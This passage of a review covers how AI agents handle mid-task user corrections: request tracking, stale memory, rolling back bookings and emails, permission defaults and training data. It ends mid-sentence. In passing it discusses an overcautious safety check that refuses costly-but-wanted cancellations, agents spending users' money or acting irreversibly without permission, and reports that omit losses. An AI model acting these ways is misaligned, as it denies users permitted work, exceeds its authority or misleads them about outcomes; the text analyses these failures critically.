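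An old value can mislead a model even when the new one is right beside it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with 74 questions about facts that had changed. For each question, the model saw four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. One version contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements. The other swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated fact.

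Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, answered all 74 questions correctly in the first version. With the outdated fact in view, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65. All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated value.

However, many of the outdated facts were true, which biased the test in their favour. In one case, the first statement named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update credited Thomas Kyd. A model may return to Beaumarchais because it learned in training that he wrote the play. Its training gives it no similar reason to prefer Tuesday over Thursday, so the outdated text probably has less effect when a user moves a booking from one to the other.

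Irrelevant text can make it harder for a model to pick out the latest fact. In a test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the number of statements grew from about 4 to 34, although the latest fact was always among them.

### How StateForge works

StateForge, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built alongside the IntentFlux benchmark, leaves the history alone and adds an up-to-date version of the request. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

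1. After each user message, a language model acting as a *tracker* applies the change to a list of current requirements. It adds new items and removes any that the user has replaced or withdrawn.
2. The tracker also removes conclusions that depended on a removed item. To make this possible, the list keeps what the user stated apart from what the agent worked out.
3. StateForge places the list between the earlier conversation and the user's new message, so the active request is among the last things the agent reads. The earlier text stays unchanged, which lets the system reuse its stored processing of that text.
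4. The agent writes its answer. A separate tracker keeps a record of formatting rules, and a final check can make the agent try again if the answer breaks them.

After "No, I meant Thursday", the list should contain Thursday, eight o'clock, six people and the email to Priya. If the agent chose the restaurant because it had a table on Tuesday, the agent should drop that choice too, along with the Monday reminder.

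Zhang and colleagues tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on 125 medium-difficulty tasks. They compared it with two existing tools that shorten the conversation history. Deep Agents keeps a rolling summary, and OpenHarness compacts the history in two stages. The scores below include partial credit.

| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
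| The full conversation | 0.367 |
| The compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the exact final request | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message, with no earlier conversation | 0.778 |

StateForge also raised the number of fully correct tasks from 33 to 46. Shortening the history made little difference, probably because an accurate summary can still be unhelpful. For example, "The user asked for Tuesday, then changed to Thursday" leaves the model to work out which day is current. A summary may also name the chosen restaurant without mentioning that the agent chose it for Tuesday.

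The improvement may not have come from StateForge's list. In a second run, the researchers compared the complete tool with two plain recaps of the conversation, giving each the same number of model calls and the same amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428, and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are too small to show that either approach is better. A designer could reasonably try a recap first, since it is simpler to build.

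The scores also vary between experiments. StateForge dropped from 0.467 to 0.428 in the second run, so only scores from the same run are safe to compare.

With an untrained 2-billion-parameter model as the tracker, the average score was 0.156, so low that the agent would probably have done better without a tracker. A 9-billion-parameter tracker scored 0.399, too close to the full-sized model's 0.428 for the test to show a difference. Keeping track of the request is evidently easier than carrying it out, so a designer can use a much smaller model for tracking, though not the smallest.

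### Reminders and exact recaps

Tack and colleagues tried two kinds of recap with GPT 5.5 on database queries. The simpler one adds the same sentence to every message after the first, telling the model to list all the conditions that apply before it answers. The other gives the model the exact current request, which the researchers knew because they had written the conversation.

In one example, a user who has been asking for a list of bank customers says "instead of listing them, I want the count". The exact recap restates the question and the three conditions that still apply: the customers are women, were born before 1950 and live in the district of Sokolov. If the user has changed a condition, the recap includes only its latest value.

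Both recaps helped. In conversations with two task switches, the exact recap raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%. No version of the conversation reached the 80% the model scored when each task came in a single message. There was less room for improvement in conversations with two revisions and no switches, where the model scored 77% without a recap.

A working system can't use the exact recap because it has no independent record of what the user wants. The result is a rough upper limit on what a better tracker could achieve.

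### Why the exact request isn't enough

In the StateForge experiment, moving from a single message to a full conversation lowered performance by 0.411 points. StateForge recovered 0.100 of those points. Supplying the exact final request recovered 0.182, so even perfect tracking of the request would have left more than half the loss.

The agent that scored 0.778 received the same final request but had no earlier conversation. Most of the remaining loss must therefore come from something in the history, unless the wording of the request made a large difference. The cause could be the old values or the length of the history, though the IntentFlux control, in which the user never changed the request, suggests that length accounts for little.

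A third possible cause is the agent's own earlier work. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the exact request only before its final answer, after it had already replied many times without it, so it may have patched an old draft that it should have discarded. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers, even when the user never changes anything. None of these experiments separates the three causes.

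Varshney and Yadav's small model could list which rules the user had withdrawn and then follow them anyway. A designer who measures only the tracker's accuracy will miss this failure.

An agent given the exact final request can do better after a long conversation than without one. On the 100 tasks with simulated delivery and travel services, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.764 when it received the exact final request after a changing conversation, compared with 0.697 when the whole request came in one message. It fully completed 31 tasks instead of 19. The earlier conversation may have helped because it contained useful search results as well as outdated requests. If so, clearing the history would remove both.

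### Rewriting, clearing and starting again

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *DYNAREV*, a benchmark for agents that operate websites. The user changes the request partway through a task, for example by asking for an overnight flight after the agent has searched for daytime ones. The researchers tested six strategies with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks, allowing up to 100 steps per task, and scored each strategy by the average share of requirements the agent met.

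| What happens when the request changes | Score | Steps | Text processed (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.647 | 50.3 | 806.7 |
| Rewrite the instructions | 0.718 | 44.9 | 658.8 |
| Clear the history | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667.2 |
| Clear the history and rewrite | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673.4 |
| Clear the history and reset the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 | 691.7 |
| Clear, reset and rewrite | 0.525 | 61.5 | 843.6 |

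The best strategy was to combine all the instructions into one updated request and continue from the same page, with a record of past actions. This also took fewer steps and less text than continuing without rewriting the request.

Clearing the history left the score almost the same. The agent no longer had outdated material to distract it, but it also lost the record of what it had tried and took about three more steps per task. Resetting the browser was worse because the agent had to repeat its searches and sometimes ran out of steps. In the restaurant example, an agent that has filled in most of a booking form should change the day there, because reloading the site would mean re-entering the party size and the hour.

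With rewriting, the agent scored higher when it kept its place in the browser but lower after a reset. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues don't explain why, and the difference may be due to chance because this test used only one model and a subset of tasks. The changes also included additions and conditional requests, so the results aren't specific to replacements.

Like any restatement of the whole request, a rewrite can drop details. If the system keeps the user's own messages in storage, it can check the rewrite against them, even if the model no longer reads them.

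### Truth maintenance

StateForge tries to remove conclusions along with the values they rest on. This idea goes back to *truth maintenance*, a method that the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. It is also called *reason maintenance*, because the system stores the reasons for each conclusion and uses them to trace the effects of a change.

A truth maintenance system labels each item "in" if it currently has a valid reason and "out" if it doesn't. Suppose "remind the user on Monday evening" has one recorded reason, that dinner is on Tuesday. When the user moves dinner to Thursday, the system labels "dinner is on Tuesday" out, follows the link to the reminder and labels that out too. The party size has no link to the day, so it stays in.

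An item can have more than one reason. If the agent chose a restaurant because it was the only one free on Tuesday, the choice is labelled out when the user changes the day. If the user had also said that they wanted to eat there, the choice still has a valid reason and stays labelled in, though the agent has to check for a table on Thursday. Items labelled out remain in storage, so if the user goes back to Tuesday, the system can restore the old plan without recomputing it.

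*Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies dependency tracking to conversations with language models. A model interprets each new message and updates a map of what depends on what. An ordinary program can then easily follow the links in that map to find everything that depended on a withdrawn statement, without calling the model again. The system adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Getting the links right is the hard part. Doyle's system relied on programs that recorded their reasons as they ran, but a language model can choose a restaurant without recording why. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its own answer can misrepresent what caused the answer. The paper proposes removing the evidence and running the original step again. If an agent says it chose a restaurant for its garden, the designer can repeat the search for Thursday and see whether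 the agent still chooses that restaurant.

A system that guesses at the links may also remove too much. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who has an itinerary and later talks about trains. The itinerary is still valid, even though the two share a topic. But if the traveller changes destination, a recommendation for the old one may no longer apply. TRACE first collects pairs of statements that might conflict, then has a verifier check whether the later statement rules out using the earlier one now.

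Models do very badly when they have to make these judgements unaided. *NAQD Env* (2026) tests them on 350 scenarios in which a premise fails and the agent should withdraw only the work that depended on it. Three models, each tested with three prompts, withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 attempts was fully correct. The models also held back useful work they should have continued, so making them more cautious wouldn't be enough.

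### Marking old values instead of erasing them

An agent that overwrites old values can't answer a question like "Which day did I say first?" Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *PACMI*, which applies truth maintenance to an agent's stored memories. Their system keeps the original text of every record and gives it one of four labels:

- *Active* records are safe to use now.
- *Needs verification* marks a record that depends on something that has changed.
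- *Historical only* marks a record that is useful mainly for questions about the past.
- *Superseded* marks an old value that a newer one has replaced.

The researchers used 100 cases, each with a question about the present, a question about the past and a question that wrongly assumed the old value still held. A system that rewrote memories in place answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. PACMI answered every question of both kinds correctly.

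The evidence for following the links is weaker. PACMI made 3 mistakes on the 300 questions, compared with 11 when it updated only the record that had directly changed. That difference could be due to chance. Each case had only six stored memories, so the model nearly always received the new information anyway. The researchers also supplied the links, so the system did not have to find them, which is the hardest part.

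### Memory between conversations

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next instead of rereading past conversations. This removes most of the old text, but an update carries over only if the assistant writes it down and keeps the note.

Patel (2026) measured this loss in *Supersede*, using 78 questions about facts that had changed between sessions. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the relevant sessions in its context, but 77% when it had to answer only from its own notes, which it rewrote after each session. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell further, from 91% to 64%.

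The notes were limited to 300 characters, or about 50 words, but raising the limit did not improve accuracy when Patel tested GPT-4.1 mini on 25 of the questions. The model answered 68% correctly when it had about two sessions to read and 28% when it had about 48, most of them irrelevant. Allowing notes 24 times as long left the second figure at 28%. The longer notes corrected four answers and made four others wrong, but they may still have had a modest effect that such a small sample would miss.

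In Patel's examples, the model had often lost the fact altogether. When asked where someone called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Patel tested only facts that had changed, so the results don't show whether notes lose updated facts more often than other facts. They do show that replacing the history with short notes can swap one error for another, because notes that leave out the old fact may also leave out the new one.

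Users also don't announce every change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *STALE* around 400 cases in which new information makes an old memory out of date without contradicting it. In one case, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the week's commute after that should not suggest cycling. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old situation still held.

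The user with the broken leg hasn't withdrawn their preference for cycling, and may want to cycle again in a few months. An assistant should therefore set the preference aside for now but keep it in the record.

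## Undoing actions already taken

When a user changes a dinner from Tuesday to Thursday, an agent can record the new day, keep the old one out of its answers, and still have a table booked for Tuesday. Fixing this takes further actions, some of which cost money or involve other people. Few researchers have built systems that can do it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and found only 27 with any way of rolling back a change. Some of the 27 can restore only their own notes, so even fewer could undo a booking or a payment.

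### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how far the agent can take them back:

- An action with *no effect on the world*, such as reading a file or searching for a free table, needs no undoing.
- An *exactly reversible* action has an opposite that restores the earlier state. Deleting a new file reverses creating it.
- A *compensable* action has no exact opposite, but a compensating action, such as a second email, can make the result acceptable.
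- An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or none at a reasonable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model can't make an action easier to undo, because that depends on the tools. A designer can help by adding a command that cancels a booking, or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

The same kind of action can fall into different classes. A restaurant may let customers cancel a booking for free until noon the day before and charge them after that. A second email can correct the date of a dinner, but if the first one told Priya about her surprise birthday party, a second can't make it a surprise again. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. That label is the better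 guide when an agent is deciding whether to send an email, but once the email has been sent, it is more useful to treat it as compensable, because a correction may still help.

Waghmare and Sufi also call an action exactly reversible only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Adding an entry to a private calendar usually meets these conditions, but adding one to a shared calendar may not, because a colleague could have seen the Tuesday dinner and made other plans.

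They labelled 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 change something. They classed 115 of those as irreversible and only 49 as tools whose effects an agent can undo or compensate for. The remaining 39 were hard to recover from, for example because a person would have to step in. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched these draft labels, and most of the others put the tool in a stricter class. A designer should therefore test whether an undo command works before relying on it.

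### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm for corrections that arrive while an agent is working. It has three stages:

1. The algorithm goes through the agent's past actions in order, looking only at the compensable and irreversible ones. It asks a language model whether each still fits the request, and stops at the first that doesn't.
2. It undoes that action and everything the agent did after it. It reverses what it can, compensates for what it can't reverse, and passes irreversible actions to a separate fallback routine.
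3. It cuts the agent's context back to just before the conflict, and the agent plans the rest of the task again.

Suppose the user in the restaurant example also asked the agent to order a cookbook as a present for Priya. The agent has taken eight steps when the user says "No, I meant Thursday".

| Step | Action | Class | Still right for Thursday? | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
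| 1 | Search for a table for six on Tuesday at eight | No effect | No, the results are for the wrong day | Keeps the results |
| 2 | Look up Priya's email address | No effect | Yes | Keeps the address |
| 3 | Put the dinner in the user's calendar on Tuesday | Exactly reversible | No | Leaves the entry in place |
| 4 | Book the table for Tuesday | Compensable | No | Cancels it for a fee |
| 5 | Pay a non-refundable deposit | Irreversible | No | Calls the fallback routine |
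| 6 | Email Priya the details | Compensable | No | Sends a correction |
| 7 | Order the cookbook | Compensable | Yes | Cancels the order |
| 8 | Set a reminder for Monday evening | Exactly reversible | No | Deletes the reminder |

The algorithm doesn't check steps 1 to 3, because none of them is compensable or irreversible. Step 4 is the first conflict, so the algorithm undoes steps 4 to 8. That deals with the table, the email and the reminder, but it also cancels a present that the user still wants. The Tuesday calendar entry and the search results for Tuesday remain. The agent may notice both when it plans again, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that it will.

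### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on StreamBench, their set of simulated jobs in event planning, travel and publishing. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps. Right after the agent takes its first compensable or irreversible action, the user changes the request in a way that contradicts that action. DeepSeek-V3 acted as the agent, and another copy of DeepSeek scored the outcome from 1 to 5, checking the simulated emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's account.

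The researchers ran 144 trials for each of seven methods, 1,008 in total. The table shows five of the methods. Wasted steps are those the agent took before the change and then discarded.

| How the agent responds | Quality | Wasted steps | Actions to undo earlier work | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 |
| Appends it to the request and carries on | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 |
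| Rolls back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
| Undoes everything and starts again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 |
| Knows the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

An agent that appends the correction and carries on treats it as an addition to the earlier request and leaves its earlier actions in place. Rolling back those actions scored 0.29 points higher than carrying on. Starting again scored slightly higher still, but the difference from rolling back could easily be due to chance.

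Rolling back discarded far less work than restarting but processed more text, averaging 136,800 tokens per run compared with 116,600. The figure of 0.78 wasted steps is also low largely because the change always came right after the action it contradicted, so the agent rarely had more than one action to undo. In the restaurant example, it would have five. When Zhai and colleagues varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model, rolling back wasted 2.10 steps when the change came latest, compared with 7.67 for restarting.

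The next table gives the quality scores by type of change.

| Type of change | Append | Roll back | Start again | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.94 |
| Restriction | 1.92 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 3.33 |
| Replacement | 2.72 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 3.68 |
| Withdrawal | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.46 | 4.94 |
| Change of order | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 3.50 |

Carrying on worked as well as rolling back for additions, such as also inviting the marketing team. For restrictions, such as a budget limit of 5,000, carrying on was much worse because the agent had already done something that broke the new limit. But a budget limit is also a kind of addition, so an agent can't decide from the type of change alone whether to undo anything. It has to check whether what it has already done fits the updated request.

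The gain for replacements was only 0.21 points, which could be chance because each score is based on about 30 runs. Withdrawals left the most room for improvement. An agent that knew from the start what the user didn't want scored 4.94, while one that had to roll back scored 2.94.

Other results in the paper weaken the case for rolling back. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08) and worse than starting again (2.48). Zhai and colleagues also varied the share of tools that were harmless or exactly reversible. When a quarter of the tools were, appending and rolling back both scored 2.92, and when half were, appending scored slightly higher. Appending scored at least 2.78 at every share and higher at some, so its reported overall average of 2.78 seems too low, and the advantage of rolling back may be smaller than the main table suggests.

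The two methods tied at 3.70 when all the tools were harmless or exactly reversible. This is expected, because the algorithm never checks for conflicts among reversible actions and so has nothing to undo. The Tuesday entry remains on the calendar for the same reason.

### Problems with the algorithm

The algorithm forms the new request by adding the correction to the old one. After "No, I meant Thursday", the request contains both Tuesday and Thursday. A model that took this literally could treat the Tuesday booking as still valid and book a second table. After "Actually, don't bother emailing Priya", the request would contain both the instruction to email her and its cancellation. The language model that does the checking may well work out what the user means, but the designer shouldn't rely on that. It would be safer to replace Tuesday with Thursday in the active request first, then check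 each action against the updated request.

Another weakness is that the published listing undoes the earliest conflicting action first and works forward, whereas the usual practice is to work backwards. That practice comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with long jobs that keep other users waiting. A *saga* breaks such a job into smaller transactions, so that other work can run in between. If the job can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the completed ones, starting with the latest.

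Undoing actions in reverse order matters because later actions often rely on earlier ones. Suppose an agent books a table and then orders a set menu for it. If it cancels the table first, it may no longer have a valid booking reference to cancel the menu. StreamBench was unlikely to reveal this problem because the agent it tested seldom had two actions to undo.

In either order, undoing everything before making a new plan is risky. If the agent cancels Tuesday and then finds that Thursday is full, the user has no table. The agent should first search for a table on Thursday, which has no side effects, and secure it before giving up the old one. If the restaurant can move a booking in one step, that is better, and the deposit may move with it. The agent should also wait to write to Priya until Thursday is confirmed. Otherwise she may get one email calling off Tuesday and another announcing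 Thursday, or a promise of a table that doesn't exist.

### Undoing only what conflicts

The cancelled cookbook is an example of an old problem in interface design. In many programs, the undo command takes back the latest action, then the one before it, and so on. Berlage points out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that users of such programs can't undo one command without also undoing everything that followed. *Selective undo* lets the user take back one earlier command and keep the later ones.

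Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm chooses the rollback point that requires the fewest resources. But the proof covers only the choice of rollback point, not the option of keeping step 7 while undoing the steps around it.

A selective version would check every action that changed something, from step 3 to step 8, against the updated request. It would correct the calendar, the booking, the email and the reminder, report the lost deposit, and leave the cookbook alone. That takes six checks instead of one, which is much less trouble than cancelling a present and ordering it again. The agent should also repeat any search that depended on the old day. If it has recorded which steps depend on the day, as a truth maintenance system does, it can find those steps without calling a model.

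Selective undo is also difficult because, as Berlage notes, an earlier action may no longer make sense in the program's current state. Suppose the user has added the babysitter's number to the Tuesday calendar entry. The agent should move the entry to Thursday, because deleting it and creating a new one would lose the number.

The problem is worse when several people share the same files or bookings. *Reflections on Undo* says selective undo is particularly important in this case, because others may have changed something between the mistake and the attempt to undo it. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* describes choosing which operations to undo by the part of the document they affected or by when they took place.

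In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers restored a copy saved before both edits. This erased both edits in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

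They found the same problem in Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. After the agent saved a change, a colleague saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the colleague's work from the project's current version and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with the earlier state would have counted the undo as a success. A proper check also has to confirm that later work is still there. In the restaurant example, the user may have phoned to ask for a high chair, and an agent that cancels and rebooks from its own notes would lose that request.

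### Tools built for undo

An agent can undo its work reliably only if it keeps track of what it did and has the means to reverse it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add both to existing agents without changing their code. RAC works as follows:

1. It enters every tool call in a log before the tool runs.
2. It pairs each tool with another that compensates for it, such as a command to book a flight with one to cancel it. Developers can declare the pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's own definition. If they haven't, RAC asks a language model to find one.
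3. If a call fails, RAC tries again or looks for an alternative. If that doesn't work, it compensates for all the agent's completed actions, starting with the latest. It takes the details it needs, such as a confirmation number, from the log.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent knows what happened.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. The same kind of agent without RAC failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. So few runs can't establish how reliable RAC is, but a stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee a clean recovery.

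RAC would need changes before it could handle corrections. It starts a rollback when something fails, but the Tuesday booking succeeded. It also undoes everything, including the cookbook. More worryingly, if it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The rollback would skip an email with no declared correction, and Priya would still expect dinner on Tuesday. Waghmare and Sufi make the safer assumption that an unknown tool is irreversible. A designer could keep RAC's log and pairs, treat unknown tools as irreversible, and add a step that picks out the actions affected by the correction.

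Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, prepare for an undo before the agent acts. CoAgent coordinates several agents that work on the same system at once. Each tool that changes something has three parts:

- *Prepare* saves whatever an undo would need. Before the agent deletes a database, for example, this part copies the contents, since nothing could reconstruct them later.
- *Execute* makes the change.
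- *Reverse* uses the saved information to restore the earlier state.

Lyu and colleagues accept that some actions, such as external emails and payments, cannot be undone. CoAgent puts agents in a fixed order and holds back each agent's irreversible actions until all the agents ahead of it have finished. A booking agent could do something similar by reporting the Tuesday booking and giving the user a moment to object before it emails Priya. The email would go out a little later, but if the user spotted the wrong day, Priya wouldn't get a second email correcting the first.

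CoAgent also limits how much an agent has to redo. When one agent changes something another has relied on, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which works out what the change affects. In one case, an agent had set up a trial release with a faulty version of some software before another agent fixed the original. The first agent corrected the version number and kept the rest of its work. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for a method that started over.

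Across ten tasks in which agents interfered with each other, CoAgent finished about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another. In five of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its own work. A user's correction is much like a change made by another agent, because something the agent relied on is no longer true. However, CoAgent deletes the saved information when an agent's session ends, and a user may not notice that a booking is for the wrong day until the next morning. A booking agent should therefore keep that information for as long as the user might ask for a change.

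An agent also has to remember what it has undone. The algorithm by Zhai and colleagues removes the Tuesday booking from the agent's context, although the agent learns the current world state before it plans again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and surroundings together but keeps information from earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent must give a reason for going back, and it then continues with a lesson about what went wrong. After a correction, the agent should keep a short factual record, such as "Tuesday table cancelled, deposit not returned, Priya emailed twice".

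### Permission to undo

An agent may know how to undo an action without having permission to. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default for each of their five classes. The examples in the table are for a user who has just said "No, I meant Thursday".

| Class | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act without asking | Search for a table on Thursday |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the user | Move the dinner in a private calendar |
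| Compensable | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved | Cancel Tuesday's table for 20 euros |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Give up a table that only the manager could restore |
| Irreversible | Act only with explicit permission | Pay a second non-refundable deposit |

When the user says "I meant Thursday", the agent can move the booking without asking if the restaurant does so for free. If the change costs 20 euros, the agent should ask first, because the user may not know about the fee and might rather keep Tuesday than pay it. So the agent should find out the price, then ask something like "Thursday at eight is available, but cancelling Tuesday costs 20 euros. Shall I switch?" This takes only a few seconds, so asking is justified under the break-even rule for questions.

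An agent should not spend the user's money to undo a booking without permission, no matter who made the mistake. But users will feel differently about the fee depending on whose mistake it was. A user who said Tuesday by accident may pay it without complaint, while one whose request the agent misheard never agreed to a Tuesday booking and could reasonably expect the company behind the agent to cover the cost.

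The second email to Priya is different because the user asked the agent to send her the details, and those details have changed. A correction completes an instruction the user has already given. It seems reasonable to let that instruction cover a correction to the same person about the same dinner, although a strict reading of the table would require fresh permission, since Waghmare and Sufi class outside messages as irreversible. The original instruction wouldn't cover much more than that. If the agent emailed the wrong Priya, the user may want to explain the mistake personally, or not draw attention to it. If the first message went to 200 customers, the agent should show the user the correction before sending it.

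Asking the user about every action soon becomes tiresome. Waghmare and Sufi applied their default rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks, with no budget approved by the user. Under these rules, the agent would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A budget would avoid some of those questions. For example, a user who says "Sort it out, as long as it's under 30 euros" has already approved a cancellation fee below that amount.

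Refusing to take any action that is hard to undo doesn't work well either. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety check that looks for a way to reverse each action before the agent takes it. The check scores the action from 0 to 1, deducting for losses such as a cancellation fee, and blocks it if the score is below 0.8. On airline tasks, the check raised the average result for four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that had done best without it got worse. In retail, one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, but they compared results only for the version that refuses. If the user is willing to pay the fee to cancel Tuesday's table, an agent that refuses to cancel it because of the fee doesn't protect them from anything.

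### What to report afterwards

When it has finished, the agent should describe the situation as it now stands, including anything it couldn't put right. In the eight-step example, it might say:

"Your table for six is now on Thursday at eight. Cancelling Tuesday cost 20 euros, as agreed, and the restaurant has kept the 30-euro deposit. I've emailed Priya the new day, but I don't know whether she has seen it. The cookbook is still on its way."

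With that information, the user can ask the restaurant to return the deposit or phone Priya. "I've changed it to Thursday" would be true but leave out the lost deposit and the possibility that Priya still expects Tuesday. The assistant doesn't need to list every search and calendar edit, as long as the user can find them in a log.

The agent should check whether each change went through before reporting on it. If a restaurant's website stops responding while the agent is cancelling a Tuesday booking, the agent doesn't know whether the booking still exists. It should look up the booking before trying to cancel again. If it still can't tell, it should say so and give the user the booking reference and the restaurant's phone number.

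A rollback can also stop halfway, because RAC ends it and reports the error when a compensating action fails. Since RAC works backwards, it could cancel the cookbook order, fail to correct the email and never get to the table booking. If it reported only the failed email, the user wouldn't know that the table was still booked for Tuesday. The agent should undo any remaining actions it safely can, then list those still in place, starting with the most urgent. If it is already Tuesday afternoon, the email is the most urgent, so the agent should first tell the user to phone Priya before she sets out.

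## Training models to handle corrections

A designer can train the model itself to handle corrections instead of adding trackers and rollback routines around it. Several studies from 2026 tried this, mostly on small models, and reported clear gains. But the models mainly learned to give the right answer after a correction, and none of the studies set out to teach an agent to cancel something it had already booked.

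### What the training data must contain

Corrections are rare in standard dialogue data such as MultiWOZ, whose conversations *CoPrUS* (Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig, 2024) calls "sterile". Designers therefore have to write corrections or generate them with another model.

If every example is a replacement, a model could score perfectly by always switching to the last value mentioned. A *matched set* prevents this by using conversations that are identical until the user's latest message, which calls for a different response in each. In the set below, the agent has already booked a table for six on Tuesday at eight and emailed Priya the details.

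| What the user says next | Tables at the end | Further email to Priya | Crude rule that would also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I meant Thursday" | Thursday | Gives the new day | Always switch to the latest day |
| "Same again on Thursday, please" | Tuesday and Thursday | Invites her to the second dinner | Book every day mentioned |
| "Should we make it Thursday? No, leave it" | Tuesday | None | Ignore the message |
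| "Is Thursday their quiz night?" | Tuesday | None | Ignore the message |
| "Actually, call the dinner off" | None | Says the dinner is off | Undo everything |

No rule in the last column passes the whole set. The designer should also build sets around the hour and the party size, so that the model doesn't learn a rule that works only for days.

The old value must also lead to a wrong result, as in IntentFlux. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* when they built matched sets from 414 problems. In one, the user wants the home cities of employees under 30, counting only cities with more than one such employee, and then suggests raising the age to 32. The original request gives only Bath, while the new one gives Bath and Bristol. If both had given the same list, the researchers would have discarded the change.

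Training conversations also need a check that details the user didn't mention in a correction stay the same. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, had annotators confirm this for test conversations that repeat a tool call after a correction. Some training conversations should also return to the original value, as in one of the four patterns that *Oh My Mistake!* (2021) adds to existing dialogues. A user who changes Tuesday to Thursday and then says "no, Tuesday was fine" shows the model that an old value can become current again.

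Finally, the data needs *traces* (step-by-step records of an agent at work) in which the agent undoes something. After "No, I meant Thursday", a good trace would show the agent booking a table for Thursday, cancelling Tuesday's and emailing Priya.

To generate corrections, Zhu and colleagues use a language model to insert the user's change, the same tool call with the new value, and the result, but no step that cancels the original request. In one example, a user sets an alarm for 7:00 and then changes it to 6:30. Repeating the call with the new time works if the tool edits the existing alarm, but if it creates a new one, both alarms will ring.

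Robotics offers some evidence that undoing earlier work needs separate attention. In *RoboThink* (2026), a trained robot controller that had started the wrong task completed the corrected one in only 7% of episodes. When the system first retraced the robot's movements, this rose to 91%, because retracing returned the robot to positions from which it could do the new task. The system retraced by following a fixed rule and learned nothing new, but the result suggests that a model that can do a task may still fail when it has to start from the middle of another.

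### Using single-message answers as an anchor

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained models to rely less on their own earlier replies. They define *contextual inertia* as a model's tendency to stick to its previous reasoning even when new information has made part of it invalid. In their analysis, GPT-4o attributed roughly 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to earlier replies. This supports the suspicion that an agent's old drafts cause many of the errors in a changing conversation, although the diagnosis comes from another language model.

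The models usually did better when they received the whole request in one message, so the researchers used that ability to guide the training:

1. They collected conversations in which the model did worse than it did with the full, corrected request in a single message.
2. The model wrote a group of alternative final replies to each conversation.
3. Each reply earned a reward for being correct, plus a smaller one for resembling what the original model would have written in response to the single message.
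4. Training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. This way of comparing replies within a group is called *GRPO*.

The reward is:

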